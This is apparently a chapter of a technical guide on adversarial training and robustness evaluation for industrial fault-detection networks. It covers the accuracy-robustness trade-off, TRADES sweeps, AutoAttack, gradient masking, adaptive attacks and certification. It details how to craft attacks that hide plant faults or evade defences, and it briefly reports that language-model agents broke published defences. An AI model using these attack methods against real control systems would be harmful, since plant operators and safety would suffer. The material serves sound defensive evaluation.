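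Ye and colleagues instead grow the network during training. They start with fewer channels and add more where the existing ones appear fully used. On CIFAR-10, the grown network reached 56.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, and used 21.4% fewer weights. A version that grew into the full ResNet-18 reached 56.5%, so the smaller final size explains little of the gain.

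It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from growth. The method also smooths the loss around the current weights, as AWP does, while the ordinary network was trained without this smoothing. The scores are for PGD, and MART also looked better under PGD than under AutoAttack. The compact network needs almost exactly as many operations as ResNet-18, so it runs no faster. At four bytes per weight, its memory falls from about 45 to 35 megabytes. That helps on an industrial computer but is still far too much for a microcontroller, which needs a network designed to be small from the start and probably a robust teacher to train it.

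## The accuracy that robustness costs

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered inputs than standard training would. Almost every input in a plant is unaltered, so the extra mistakes occur in daily operation, while the training helps only during an attack.

The loss in clean accuracy is the standard network's clean accuracy minus that of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, measured on the same test data. The gain in robust accuracy is the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy minus the standard network's, measured under the same attack and perturbation budget. Both differ from the gap between a single network's clean and robust accuracy, which standard networks also have.

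Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained both kinds of network on four image datasets and attacked them with ten-step PGD. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from some of the classes in a large photograph collection. The results are percentages.

| Data | L∞ budget | Standard: clean | Standard: attacked | PGD training: clean | PGD training: attacked |
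|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.2 | 59.8 | 99.3 | 97.2 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 95.9 | 2.7 | 91.7 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 83.5 | 43.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.5 | 7.9 | 90.3 | 82.3 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 43.5 points. On MNIST, it made the network more robust without lowering clean accuracy. The loss of clean accuracy on Restricted ImageNet was small partly because the perturbation budget was a sixth of the one for CIFAR-10.

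Results on CIFAR-10 have improved since then. In the 2026 runs by Wang, Ye and colleagues, PGD training without extra data reached 87.5% clean accuracy and 51.0% under AutoAttack on a WideResNet. Larger networks trained on generated images do better. Bartoldson and colleagues reported 74% robust accuracy in 2024. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party list of RobustBench leaderboard results, omits that result and gives 71.1% as the highest.

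A plant that can run two networks may also be able to avoid the loss of clean accuracy. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists a mixed classifier, which combines a standard network with a robust one, at 95.2% clean and 68.1% robust accuracy. The list needs checking, though, because it also includes a randomised network at 82.6% robust accuracy, far above Bartoldson and colleagues' result. Randomness can make an attack fail without making the network more robust.

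### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the trade-off is unavoidable. Each record belongs to class +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label in 95% of records and its opposite in the other 5%. In this version, each record also has 100 weak features with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.3 for class +1 and −0.3 for class −1. A comparable fault in a plant would trip one fairly reliable switch and slightly shift a hundred noisy readings.

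A single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has the same mean of 0.3 but a standard deviation of 0.1, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, so standard training relies on the weak features instead. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 moves the average from 0.3 to −0.3, and it then has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift moves the strong feature from 1 to 0.4, which doesn't change its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time.

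No way of combining the features avoids this trade-off. Records whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average around −0.3 make up 5% of class −1 in clean data and 95% of class +1 under attack. The classifier has to treat the two groups alike, so for each point of clean accuracy it gains from the first group, it loses 19 points of robust accuracy in the second. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%, however much data it is trained on.

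The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the attacker's budget, ε. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can only reduce the average to 0.2, and the average still has the right sign 97.7% of the time, which is better than the strong feature. The two are equally accurate under attack at a budget of about 0.14. An engineer who sets the budget higher than the real threat requires may therefore give up accuracy unnecessarily.

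### A conflict in the data

Tsipras and colleagues think that real data contain the same conflict. In a linear classifier for MNIST, standard training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. When they trained on the well-correlated pixels alone, the classifier was robust without adversarial training. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Ilyas and colleagues make a similar argument about features in general. Wang, Ding and Wang summarise it as a conflict over features that predict the label but can be destroyed by small changes.

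*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this kind of example does not produce proper adversarial examples, because the altered record now looks like a typical member of the other class. Indeed, if the strong feature is +1 and the weak ones average −0.3, the odds in clean data are about 3.5 million to one that the label is −1. The objection is fair for images, where the label describes what the picture shows. But in a plant the label describes the machine, and a faulty machine is still faulty after someone forges its readings.

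Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects the data explanation because people seem to classify images both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. Neither argument applies easily to a window of 52 process readings, because there is no comparable human standard for such data.

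### Too few samples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) uses a simpler model of the data, in which each record is a fixed vector multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise on every input. In this model, a single training record can be enough for high clean accuracy. Robust accuracy under an L∞ budget requires the number of records to grow at least in proportion to √d, where d is the number of inputs, according to the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).

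A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. Suppose every entry of the fixed vector is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of σ. A simple classifier uses as its weights the average of n training records, each multiplied by its label. Each weight is then 1 plus an error of about σ/√n. On a new clean record, the effects of these errors mostly cancel, and one training record is enough if σ² is small compared with √d. An L∞ attack can make the effects add up, because it reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The classifier stays robust only if σ/√n is below a constant, so n must grow with σ², which can be of order √d.

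This explains why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* how clean accuracy can fall even when every altered record has the correct label. In a numerical version of their example, the output depends on three inputs with true weights (1, 0, 1). The only training record is (0, 0, 1), and the algorithm picks the smallest weights that fit it, (0, 0, 1). Adding the record (1, 1, 0) changes the smallest fitting weights to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the first input has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.5. Adding one more record, (1, −1, 0), would make all three weights correct and remove the error.

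The evidence from images is mixed on whether more training data reduces the drop in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop shrank as they added labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when samples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it only as the training set grew. An engineer can find out which pattern a plant's data follows by training on a quarter, a half and all of the available records and comparing the drop each time.

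*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled data removed most of the loss of clean accuracy in an artificial problem. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled images reached 89.7% clean and 59.5% robust accuracy, according to leaderboard rows reproduced in *Initial Query*, a test log on Nicholas Carlini's website. Both figures are higher than those of Wang, Ye and colleagues for the same architecture without extra data. The training settings differ, but the comparison suggests that a shortage of data accounts for part of the loss.

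### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran describes a task where high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy are both possible, but not for a simple model. Every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time. With 22,500 features, their sum averages 450 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 150, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by up to 11,250, which is almost always enough to make the sign wrong. Every linear classifier is vulnerable to such an attack. But a classifier that rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes every permitted change and is still right 99.9% of the time.

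Rounding works because the features are discrete, like the reported state of a pump. It doesn't help with a continuous pressure reading. In Nakkiran's other example, one faint feature reveals the answer, but the attacker can erase it. A robust classifier must then compute the answer from the remaining inputs, which can take exponentially more computation.

Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that the trade-off in deep networks arises because the networks are too simple, since they can fit even randomly labelled data. Yang and colleagues' results support this doubt. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93.5% of attacked ones, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training data but did not perform as well on test images. A much smaller network for a camera or a PLC could still be too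 simple.

### The training method

Yang and colleagues argue that existing training methods cause the loss of accuracy. They measured the L∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.22, about seven times the perturbation budget. On the house numbers, the smallest distance was more than three times the budget after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

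If any two classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class with the nearest possible member is right under any change smaller than r. Such a change leaves a record less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for such data, and the problem is how to train it.

Large distances between samples are limited evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. No classifier can be both on the 100-feature task, yet in a sample of 50,000 records from it, the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than three times the budget of 0.6 apart. With so many noisy features, at least one differs widely by chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish what holds for the underlying distribution. The same caution applies to the check that a normal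 and a faulty record differ by more than 2ε in some reading. Passing it does not rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness, although failing it proves that there is one.

Their experiments with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, are better evidence. For TRADES with β = 3 on the house numbers, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. It also raised the clean accuracy of standard training slightly, to 96.7%, so the gap in clean accuracy between standard training and TRADES fell from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, dropout again improved both accuracies under TRADES, but with PGD training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4.

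### Theory and methods from 2026

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) supports both the data and the sample explanations. It studies transformers that learn a new task from examples in their input, without changing their weights. For Gaussian data, it proves that the trade-off can persist even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples. It also proves that robust prediction needs a number of examples proportional to √d to get as close to its best possible accuracy as standard prediction gets to its own with one example.

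His analysis shows which inputs a robust classifier relies on less. When the inputs vary independently, the best standard classifier gives input i the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its mean for class +1 and $\lambda_i$ its variance. The best robust classifier under an L2 budget uses $\mu_i/(\lambda_i + \tau)$, where τ grows with the budget. If all the variances were equal, τ would shrink every weight by the same factor and clean accuracy would not change. Suppose instead that sensor A has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while sensor B has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, and the standard weights of 1 and 10 give 92% clean accuracy. An attack with an L2 budget of 0.3 cuts this to 24%. The robust weights, about 0.72 and 0.25, give 85% clean and 76% robust accuracy. Sensor B resembles a tightly controlled process variable,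 which is precise, but a small perturbation can override it.

Kumano also tested larger transformers on tasks with two image classes. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, another set of photographs, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6% and robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The clean results varied by about four points between runs, so the loss on Caltech-256 may be partly due to chance.

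Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, agree with Nakkiran. They prove that if the classifier is flexible enough, adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the best boundary for clean data by a distance at most proportional to ε for a smooth boundary and to √ε for one with corners.

This guarantee is of little practical use to a plant. It limits how far the boundary moves, not how many errors result, and its constant can grow with the number of inputs. With finite data, it requires more than $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ records, which is 10⁷⁸ for 52 inputs and ε = 0.1. The guarantee also does not refute the 100-feature example. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers.

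Two new training methods suggest that the training procedure causes some of the lost accuracy on clean images. Wang, Ye and colleagues found that weakening the attack on images near the decision boundary improves clean accuracy without hurting robustness, so part of the usual loss is unnecessary. They suspect that these images, when fully attacked, form no pattern the network can learn. Their method therefore uses a weaker attack on them. It also adds a loss term that penalises differences between the network's output for a blend of two attacked versions of an image and the same blend of its outputs for the clean versions.

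Wang, Ding and Wang suggest that full adversarial fine-tuning disturbs many pretrained weights that robustness does not need. But in their own test, zeroing the 5% of weights most important for robustness cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so clean accuracy depends heavily on the same weights.

These explanations can all be partly right, and the main one may differ between plants. The network's results on training and validation data help to narrow down the main cause in a given plant.

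| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy is low even on training data, and a larger network raises it | Model too simple | More capacity |
| Robust accuracy is high on training data and low on validation data | Too few samples, or training that generalises poorly | More fault runs, unlabelled records, weight averaging, dropout |
| A larger network does not help, but a smaller test budget does | Classes overlap within the budget | A smaller budget if the threat model allows it, or a protected sensor |
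| A weaker attack on boundary records raises clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy unchanged | Training method | Budgets for individual examples |

### The faults that lose most

The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes work that found that both the accuracy and the robustness of adversarially trained networks vary between classes. Yang and colleagues warn that average accuracy can hide errors in a class that makes up a negligible share of the data.

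An invented example with a single reading shows why adversarial training reduces detection most for rare and hard-to-distinguish faults. Normal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the mean to 4 or 6. The classifier raises an alarm when the reading exceeds a threshold. Standard training chooses the threshold that minimises total errors on clean readings, while adversarial training minimises total errors when an attacker can shift each reading by up to 1. The table shows how many *unaltered* faulty records each threshold detects.

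| Mean reading during the fault | Normal records per faulty record | Detected after standard training | Detected after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 6 | 90 | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| 4 | 10 | 92.3% | 80.2% |
| 4 | 90 | 80.9% | 40.1% |

The attack can raise normal readings and lower faulty ones, shrinking the gap between them from 4 to 2. When the classes are that close, favouring the common class is the easiest way to reduce total errors. In the last row, the threshold rises from 3.1 to 4.25. The model then detects the fault half as often, but its overall clean accuracy only falls from 99.7% to 99.3%.

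The classifier detects this fault even less often under attack. It detects 45% of the attacked faulty records with the standard threshold and 11% with the adversarial one, so adversarial training has made the fault easier to hide. Every average nevertheless makes the training look successful. Overall robust accuracy, for example, rises from 97.7% to 99.0% because there are fewer false alarms.

The most dangerous faults in a plant are often rare, partly because maintenance and safety systems exist to prevent them. Giving rare faults more weight in the loss can help detect them. Counting each missed fault in the last row nine times returns clean detection after adversarial training to 80%, but raises the false alarm rate from about one in 90,000 normal readings to one in 1,200. The survey cites a finding that adjusting class weights lowered overall performance, as expected when the unweighted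 loss already minimises total errors. Whether the extra alarms are worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Each setting of the training method gives one pair of clean and robust accuracies, and the pairs trace a curve. Yang and colleagues trained with TRADES at three values of β, the weight on keeping the model's outputs similar for clean and attacked inputs. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, both in per cent.

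| β | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3 / 96.6 | 85.0 / 43.7 | 92.3 / 79.9 |
| 3 | 99.0 / 96.7 | 85.6 / 46.6 | 90.8 / 82.3 |
| 6 | 97.5 / 93.7 | 84.5 / 48.6 | 88.9 / 82.1 |

Some values of β give lower clean accuracy than others with no gain in robustness. On CIFAR-10, β = 3 beat β = 1 on both measures. On MNIST, with the smaller of two networks, the usual value of 6 was worse on both than either alternative. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points and did not improve robustness. Without a sweep, an engineer could easily choose such a value and blame the lost accuracy on an unavoidable trade-off.

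For a plant, the sweep could go as follows:

1. Take the test attack and test budget from the threat model and use them for every network.
2. Train a standard network as the reference. Then train the same architecture with TRADES at β = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, or with PGD at a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the budget, using several random seeds for each setting.
3. Plot clean against robust accuracy on validation data, and discard any setting that another one clearly beats on both.
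4. For each remaining setting, list the false alarm rate and the detection rate of every fault, with and without the attack.
5. Discard the settings that detect too few of the dangerous faults or raise too many false alarms. Choose the one with the highest robust accuracy from the rest.
6. Measure the chosen network once on test data that played no part in the choice.

Varying β in TRADES and varying the training budget can produce different networks. A network trained with a small budget may resist small changes but fail completely against an attacker with the full budget. In the 100-feature example, training at ε = 0.1 would still favour the weak features, and an attacker with a budget of 0.6 could reverse them. TRADES can train at the full budget and use β to change only how much the attacked records count.

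Results for rare faults are uncertain because there are few records to test on. With 20 recorded cases, each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points, and even a network that detects all 20 could have a true miss rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence. The cases counted should be separate fault runs, not overlapping windows. A table that gives "18 of 20 runs" beside the percentage helps the reader judge how far to trust a difference between two settings.

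## Testing whether the robustness is real

Robust accuracy is a sound basis for comparing settings only if it was measured with a strong attack. A weak attack overstates the robustness of every network, and of some far more than others. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 defended models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had claimed in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models.

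### The tests in order

1. Write down the permitted changes, the test records and what counts as a successful attack before running anything.
2. Run PGD with at least 100 steps and several random restarts.
3. Run AutoAttack.
4. Run an attack that uses no gradients.
5. Craft adversarial examples on a surrogate model and feed them to the network.
6. Design an adaptive attack against whatever the plant's system does beyond running a plain network.

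A record counts as robust only if it survives every attack and every restart.

In step 2, the attack should run until the loss stops rising. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) needed between 100 and 10,000 iterations in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The quantity the attack maximises can matter more than its step size. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Their most successful PGD attack with a fixed step size left an average accuracy of 54.8% when it maximised the usual cross-entropy loss, and 50.4% when it maximised the gap between the strongest wrong output and the right one. Setting the step size automatically lowered these figures by only about another percentage point.

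AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step of 2ε and halve it when progress stalls. The first maximises cross-entropy, and the second pushes the record towards nine wrong labels in turn. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs and tries up to 5,000 random changes. Users have nothing to tune, so they can't weaken the test by accident, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard.

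Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for images, so a plant's engineer has to adapt it. Dividing each reading by its own budget turns many budgets into a single ε of 1, but the code must then clip to each sensor's physical range instead of to 0 and 1. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try nine wrong labels, which requires at least ten classes. Their loss also uses the third and fourth largest outputs, so it doesn't work for a detector whose only outputs are "normal" and "attack". AutoAttack also doesn't enforce rate limits or mass balances, so it searches a larger set of readings than the real attacker can. A poor score therefore calls for a second run with constrained PGD, because it may come from impossible readings.

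Square Attack also needs to be changed, because it alters square areas of pixels, and neighbouring columns in a table of process readings may be unrelated. A random search that shifts one sensor's readings over a stretch of time is probably a better match.

Faulty attack software can make a network look more robust than it is. Brunner, Reif and Rejzek, in *Improving Resilience And Robustness In Artificial Intelligence Systems*, recommend choosing attacks for verification mainly by how often they succeed, and mention the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) as a source of ready-made ones. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART, a gap they attribute to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of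 loss. An engineer can catch such a fault by first attacking a copy of the plant's network that was trained without adversarial examples. If the copy's accuracy doesn't collapse at a generous budget, the attack probably isn't working.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking makes a network look robust by depriving the attack of a useful gradient, but the network's errors remain. For example, multiplying the two-sensor classifier's weights by 1,000 leaves its decisions unchanged but increases the margin from 0.8 to 800. The gradient of the logistic loss shrinks to about e⁻⁸⁰⁰, which a computer stores as zero. FGSM and PGD then leave the readings unchanged, so the model appears robust, even though an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can still move the readings to (0.2, 0.5) and flip the label. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its outputs by a constant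 was enough to make PGD's result much more accurate.

Gradient masking can appear even in networks built without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard white-box attacks on three convolutional networks failed even with an unlimited budget, because rounding had turned the gradients into zeros. The attacks worked once they targeted the difference between the two outputs. A plant's two-class detector could have the same problem if it is trained until it is almost certain of every answer.

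Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking. None of them should appear if the white-box attack works properly.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step ones | The extra steps should find changes at least as harmful |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows, and more |
| Accuracy stays above zero as ε grows without limit | An unlimited attacker can replace the record with one from another class |
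| Random search succeeds where gradients fail | A gradient should be a better guide than chance |
| A larger ε does not cause more errors | The larger set contains every change in the smaller one |

For the unlimited-budget test only, the engineer should let the attack change every signal in the plant. If the attack can't change a hard-wired temperature sensor, for example, the network may legitimately keep some accuracy however far the other readings move.

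*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) shows the second sign clearly. The researchers trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses instead of minimising the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network kept 48.8% accuracy under a PGD attack that used its own gradients, but adversarial examples crafted on an ordinarily trained copy cut its accuracy to 8.3%. Under Square Attack, its accuracy was 12.0%, about the same as the ordinary network's 11.6%.

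Zou and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose adding adversarial training, which they say gives protection at two levels. But the combined network shows the same sign. Its accuracy was 46.9% under attacks that used its own gradients and only 22.6% under examples from an adversarially trained surrogate. Testing with PGD alone would have given about twice the accuracy found with the surrogate attack. The combination still beat ordinary adversarial training in most of their tests, so part of the gain may be real.

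A network can show none of the five signs and still be masking its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as sufficient proof, although it misses some cases. Masking can also arise during adversarial training, both in catastrophic overfitting and in unstable runs of TRADES. In one such run, reported in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, accuracy under ten-step PGD changed only slightly during an epoch in which two measures of gradient quality changed sharply.

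### Adaptive attacks

The case for step 6 is mostly historical. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference relied on masked gradients. Attacks designed for each defence reduced the accuracy of six of them to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh to 55%. PGD adversarial training was one of the two without masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but they often reused an attack that had broken a different defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation.

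Their advice is to keep the attack simple:

- Attack the whole system, including its preprocessing, as one function.
- If it has many parts, find the one or two on which the defence depends.
- Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to doing harm.
- If the gradient is unreliable, try a search that uses only outputs.
- If the system makes random choices, average the gradient over many of them.

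Tramèr and colleagues insist that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, whereas Croce and Hein wanted a test that needs no expertise. The two positions are compatible, since Croce and Hein call their test, AutoAttack, a minimum. A plant network defended only by plain adversarial training gives an adaptive attack little extra to exploit. Adaptive attacks matter much more when the system also smooths its inputs, rejects suspicious records or takes a vote among several models.

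Automated tests can also target the wrong misclassifications. Some defences add dummy classes, which do no harm when an input lands in one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that AutoAttack pushes inputs only as far as the dummy class and so badly overestimates the robustness of these defences. A similar problem arises in fault diagnosis when two fault labels lead to the same shutdown. Swapping them does no harm, so the test should instead try to make the network label faulty records "normal".

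Carlini, Rando and colleagues report in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that, by early 2025, later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. They also asked language-model agents to break 51 implementations of published defences, and the best agent succeeded on 21%. Those models are long out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of this work an attacker could automate now. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that remain effective against adaptive attacks, but says its protection does not transfer to other threat models.

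### Attacks that the training left out

Passing all six steps shows only that a network is robust to the changes in its threat model. Tests with changes outside the threat model show how quickly the network loses that protection.

Adversarial training gives some protection against a new type of attack when the changes are similar in size to those used in training. In the comparison by Wang, Mo and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained only on L∞ attacks came within about four points of one trained on both norms when tested with an L2 attack. Zou and colleagues found no such benefit when the changes were much larger. They trained a network on single-step attacks with an L∞ budget of 3/255 and tested it with an L2 budget of 7. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that L2 budget changes each value by about 32/255, ten times the training budget. The trained network's accuracy was 4.96%, compared with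 5.00% for the undefended network.

Accuracy should also be measured at several attack budgets, including ones larger than the assumed budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that networks trained with GradAlign had an accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.8% at 8/255, 30.1% at 12/255, 19.6% at 16/255 and 7.9% at 32/255. An attacker who can exceed an assumed budget of 8/255 by half would therefore do considerably more damage. Two networks with equal accuracy at the assumed budget may also differ at larger ones, and *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) examines how such comparisons change as the budget grows.

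*MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack. Under the worst-case attack across those types, all 16 did worse than random guessing.

A patch lies far outside the usual budgets. Suppose it covers 1% of a 224 by 224 colour image and changes each value there by 0.5. Each change is 16 times an L∞ budget of 8/255. The patch's L2 norm is about 19, whereas changing every pixel in the image by 8/255 gives a norm of 12. A good score against faint noise therefore doesn't measure robustness to patches, and an inspection system exposed to them needs its own test with patches. The test should include the camera where possible. When Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned their altered ballots, the attacks became drastically weaker, but some still worked well enough to swing a close race.

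Robustness to natural disturbances needs a separate test because adversarial training can reduce it. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped against fine-grained noise but hurt accuracy on images with fog or low contrast. The equivalent test for process data is to add measured instrument noise, a slow offset, a stuck value and missing readings, then compare the network's results with those of the ordinary network. Changes in the plant itself over the years should be tracked by monitoring in operation.

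### What a certificate adds

An attack can prove that a network is vulnerable by finding one harmful change, but a failed attack does not prove that the network is robust. A certificate proves that no change in a stated set can alter the network's classification of a given record. Certified accuracy is the share of test records that the network classifies correctly and that have such a certificate. For a given network and set of changes, the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy measured under any attack.

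Interval bounds are the simplest kind of proof. The algorithm replaces each input with the range the attacker can reach and carries the ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose two readings, 0.5 and 0.2, may each change by up to 0.1 in either direction, and a hidden layer computes their sum and their difference. The sum lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and the difference between 0.1 and 0.5. If the output is 0.5 times the sum plus 1.5 times the difference, interval arithmetic proves that it is at least 0.40. The real minimum is 0.50. The bound is too low because the calculation uses the second reading's lowest value for the sum and its highest value for the difference, and the reading can't have both values at once.

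This slack grows with depth, and the bounds for ordinary networks are usually useless. Certified training therefore includes the bound in the loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bound is tight. This lowers accuracy. De Palma and colleagues (2024) reported about 63% certified and 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and about 35% and 53% at 8/255. PGD training at 8/255 keeps far more clean accuracy, and the resulting networks withstand AutoAttack on about half of the images, but their robustness is not proven.

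Small networks are easier to verify. Wong and colleagues' exact solver could prove nearly all digits safe for their small MNIST networks, and many sensor models are no larger. Interval bounds can also use a different perturbation budget for each sensor, including zero. The bounds don't account for mass balances, so the proof is more cautious than necessary but still valid.

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. The system adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the label that wins the vote. If the winner's true share of the vote is at least p, with p above one half, no change with an L2 norm smaller than

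$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. For 52 process variables, this covers an attacker who shifts all of them by up to 0.08 at once.

The proof applies only to the vote, not to the network inside it, so the plant has to run the vote. The proof is also statistical, because p is estimated from a sample. A hundred thousand votes through the hypothetical 100,000-weight sensor network would take about 0.02 seconds on the processor assumed earlier, which is fast enough when readings arrive every three minutes. For a large image network, that many votes would be a heavy load. More noise allows a larger radius but lowers accuracy, because it hides more of the fault.

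Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who proved this radius in 2019, certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about a third of one grey level per value. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* makes the point more generally, that certified radii are typically smaller than changes nobody can see. A certificate for visual inspection therefore mostly covers attacks too faint to matter. Certification is worth trying for a small sensor network with perturbation budgets close to instrument error.

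### What changes for time series

As in training, the attack should alter the recorded series first and cut the windows afterwards. To hide a fault that lasts for 200 windows, the attacker must keep the alarm silent in all of them, so the attack should minimise the *highest* alarm score in the run. A test that attacks each overlapping window separately might report 5% robust accuracy even though no single forged series silences all 200. To cause a false alarm, the attacker needs to trigger only one window, so the attack should maximise the highest score. An attack that uses the entire recording draws on later readings that a live intruder would not have, so its result tends to understate robustness.

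Robust accuracy is a poor measure when faults are rare, because a network that labels everything "normal" scores well under any attack. More useful measures are the share of separate fault runs detected, the delay before detection and the number of false alarms per day, each with and without the attack. With one window a minute, even a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms a week. The engineer should set the alarm threshold on clean validation data and keep it fixed, because a real operator can't readjust it after learning which attack is coming.

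Plant data often pass through a step that has no useful gradient. A converter may round the readings, or the historian may store a new value only when the change exceeds a deadband. A small change to the input then usually leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. Athalye and colleagues' remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation, uses the real step in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. When the step's output stays close to its input, as with rounding, the approximation can be the identity function. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations. Replacing the step in both passes works much worse, because the gradients are then computed from inputs that differ from those the network receives.

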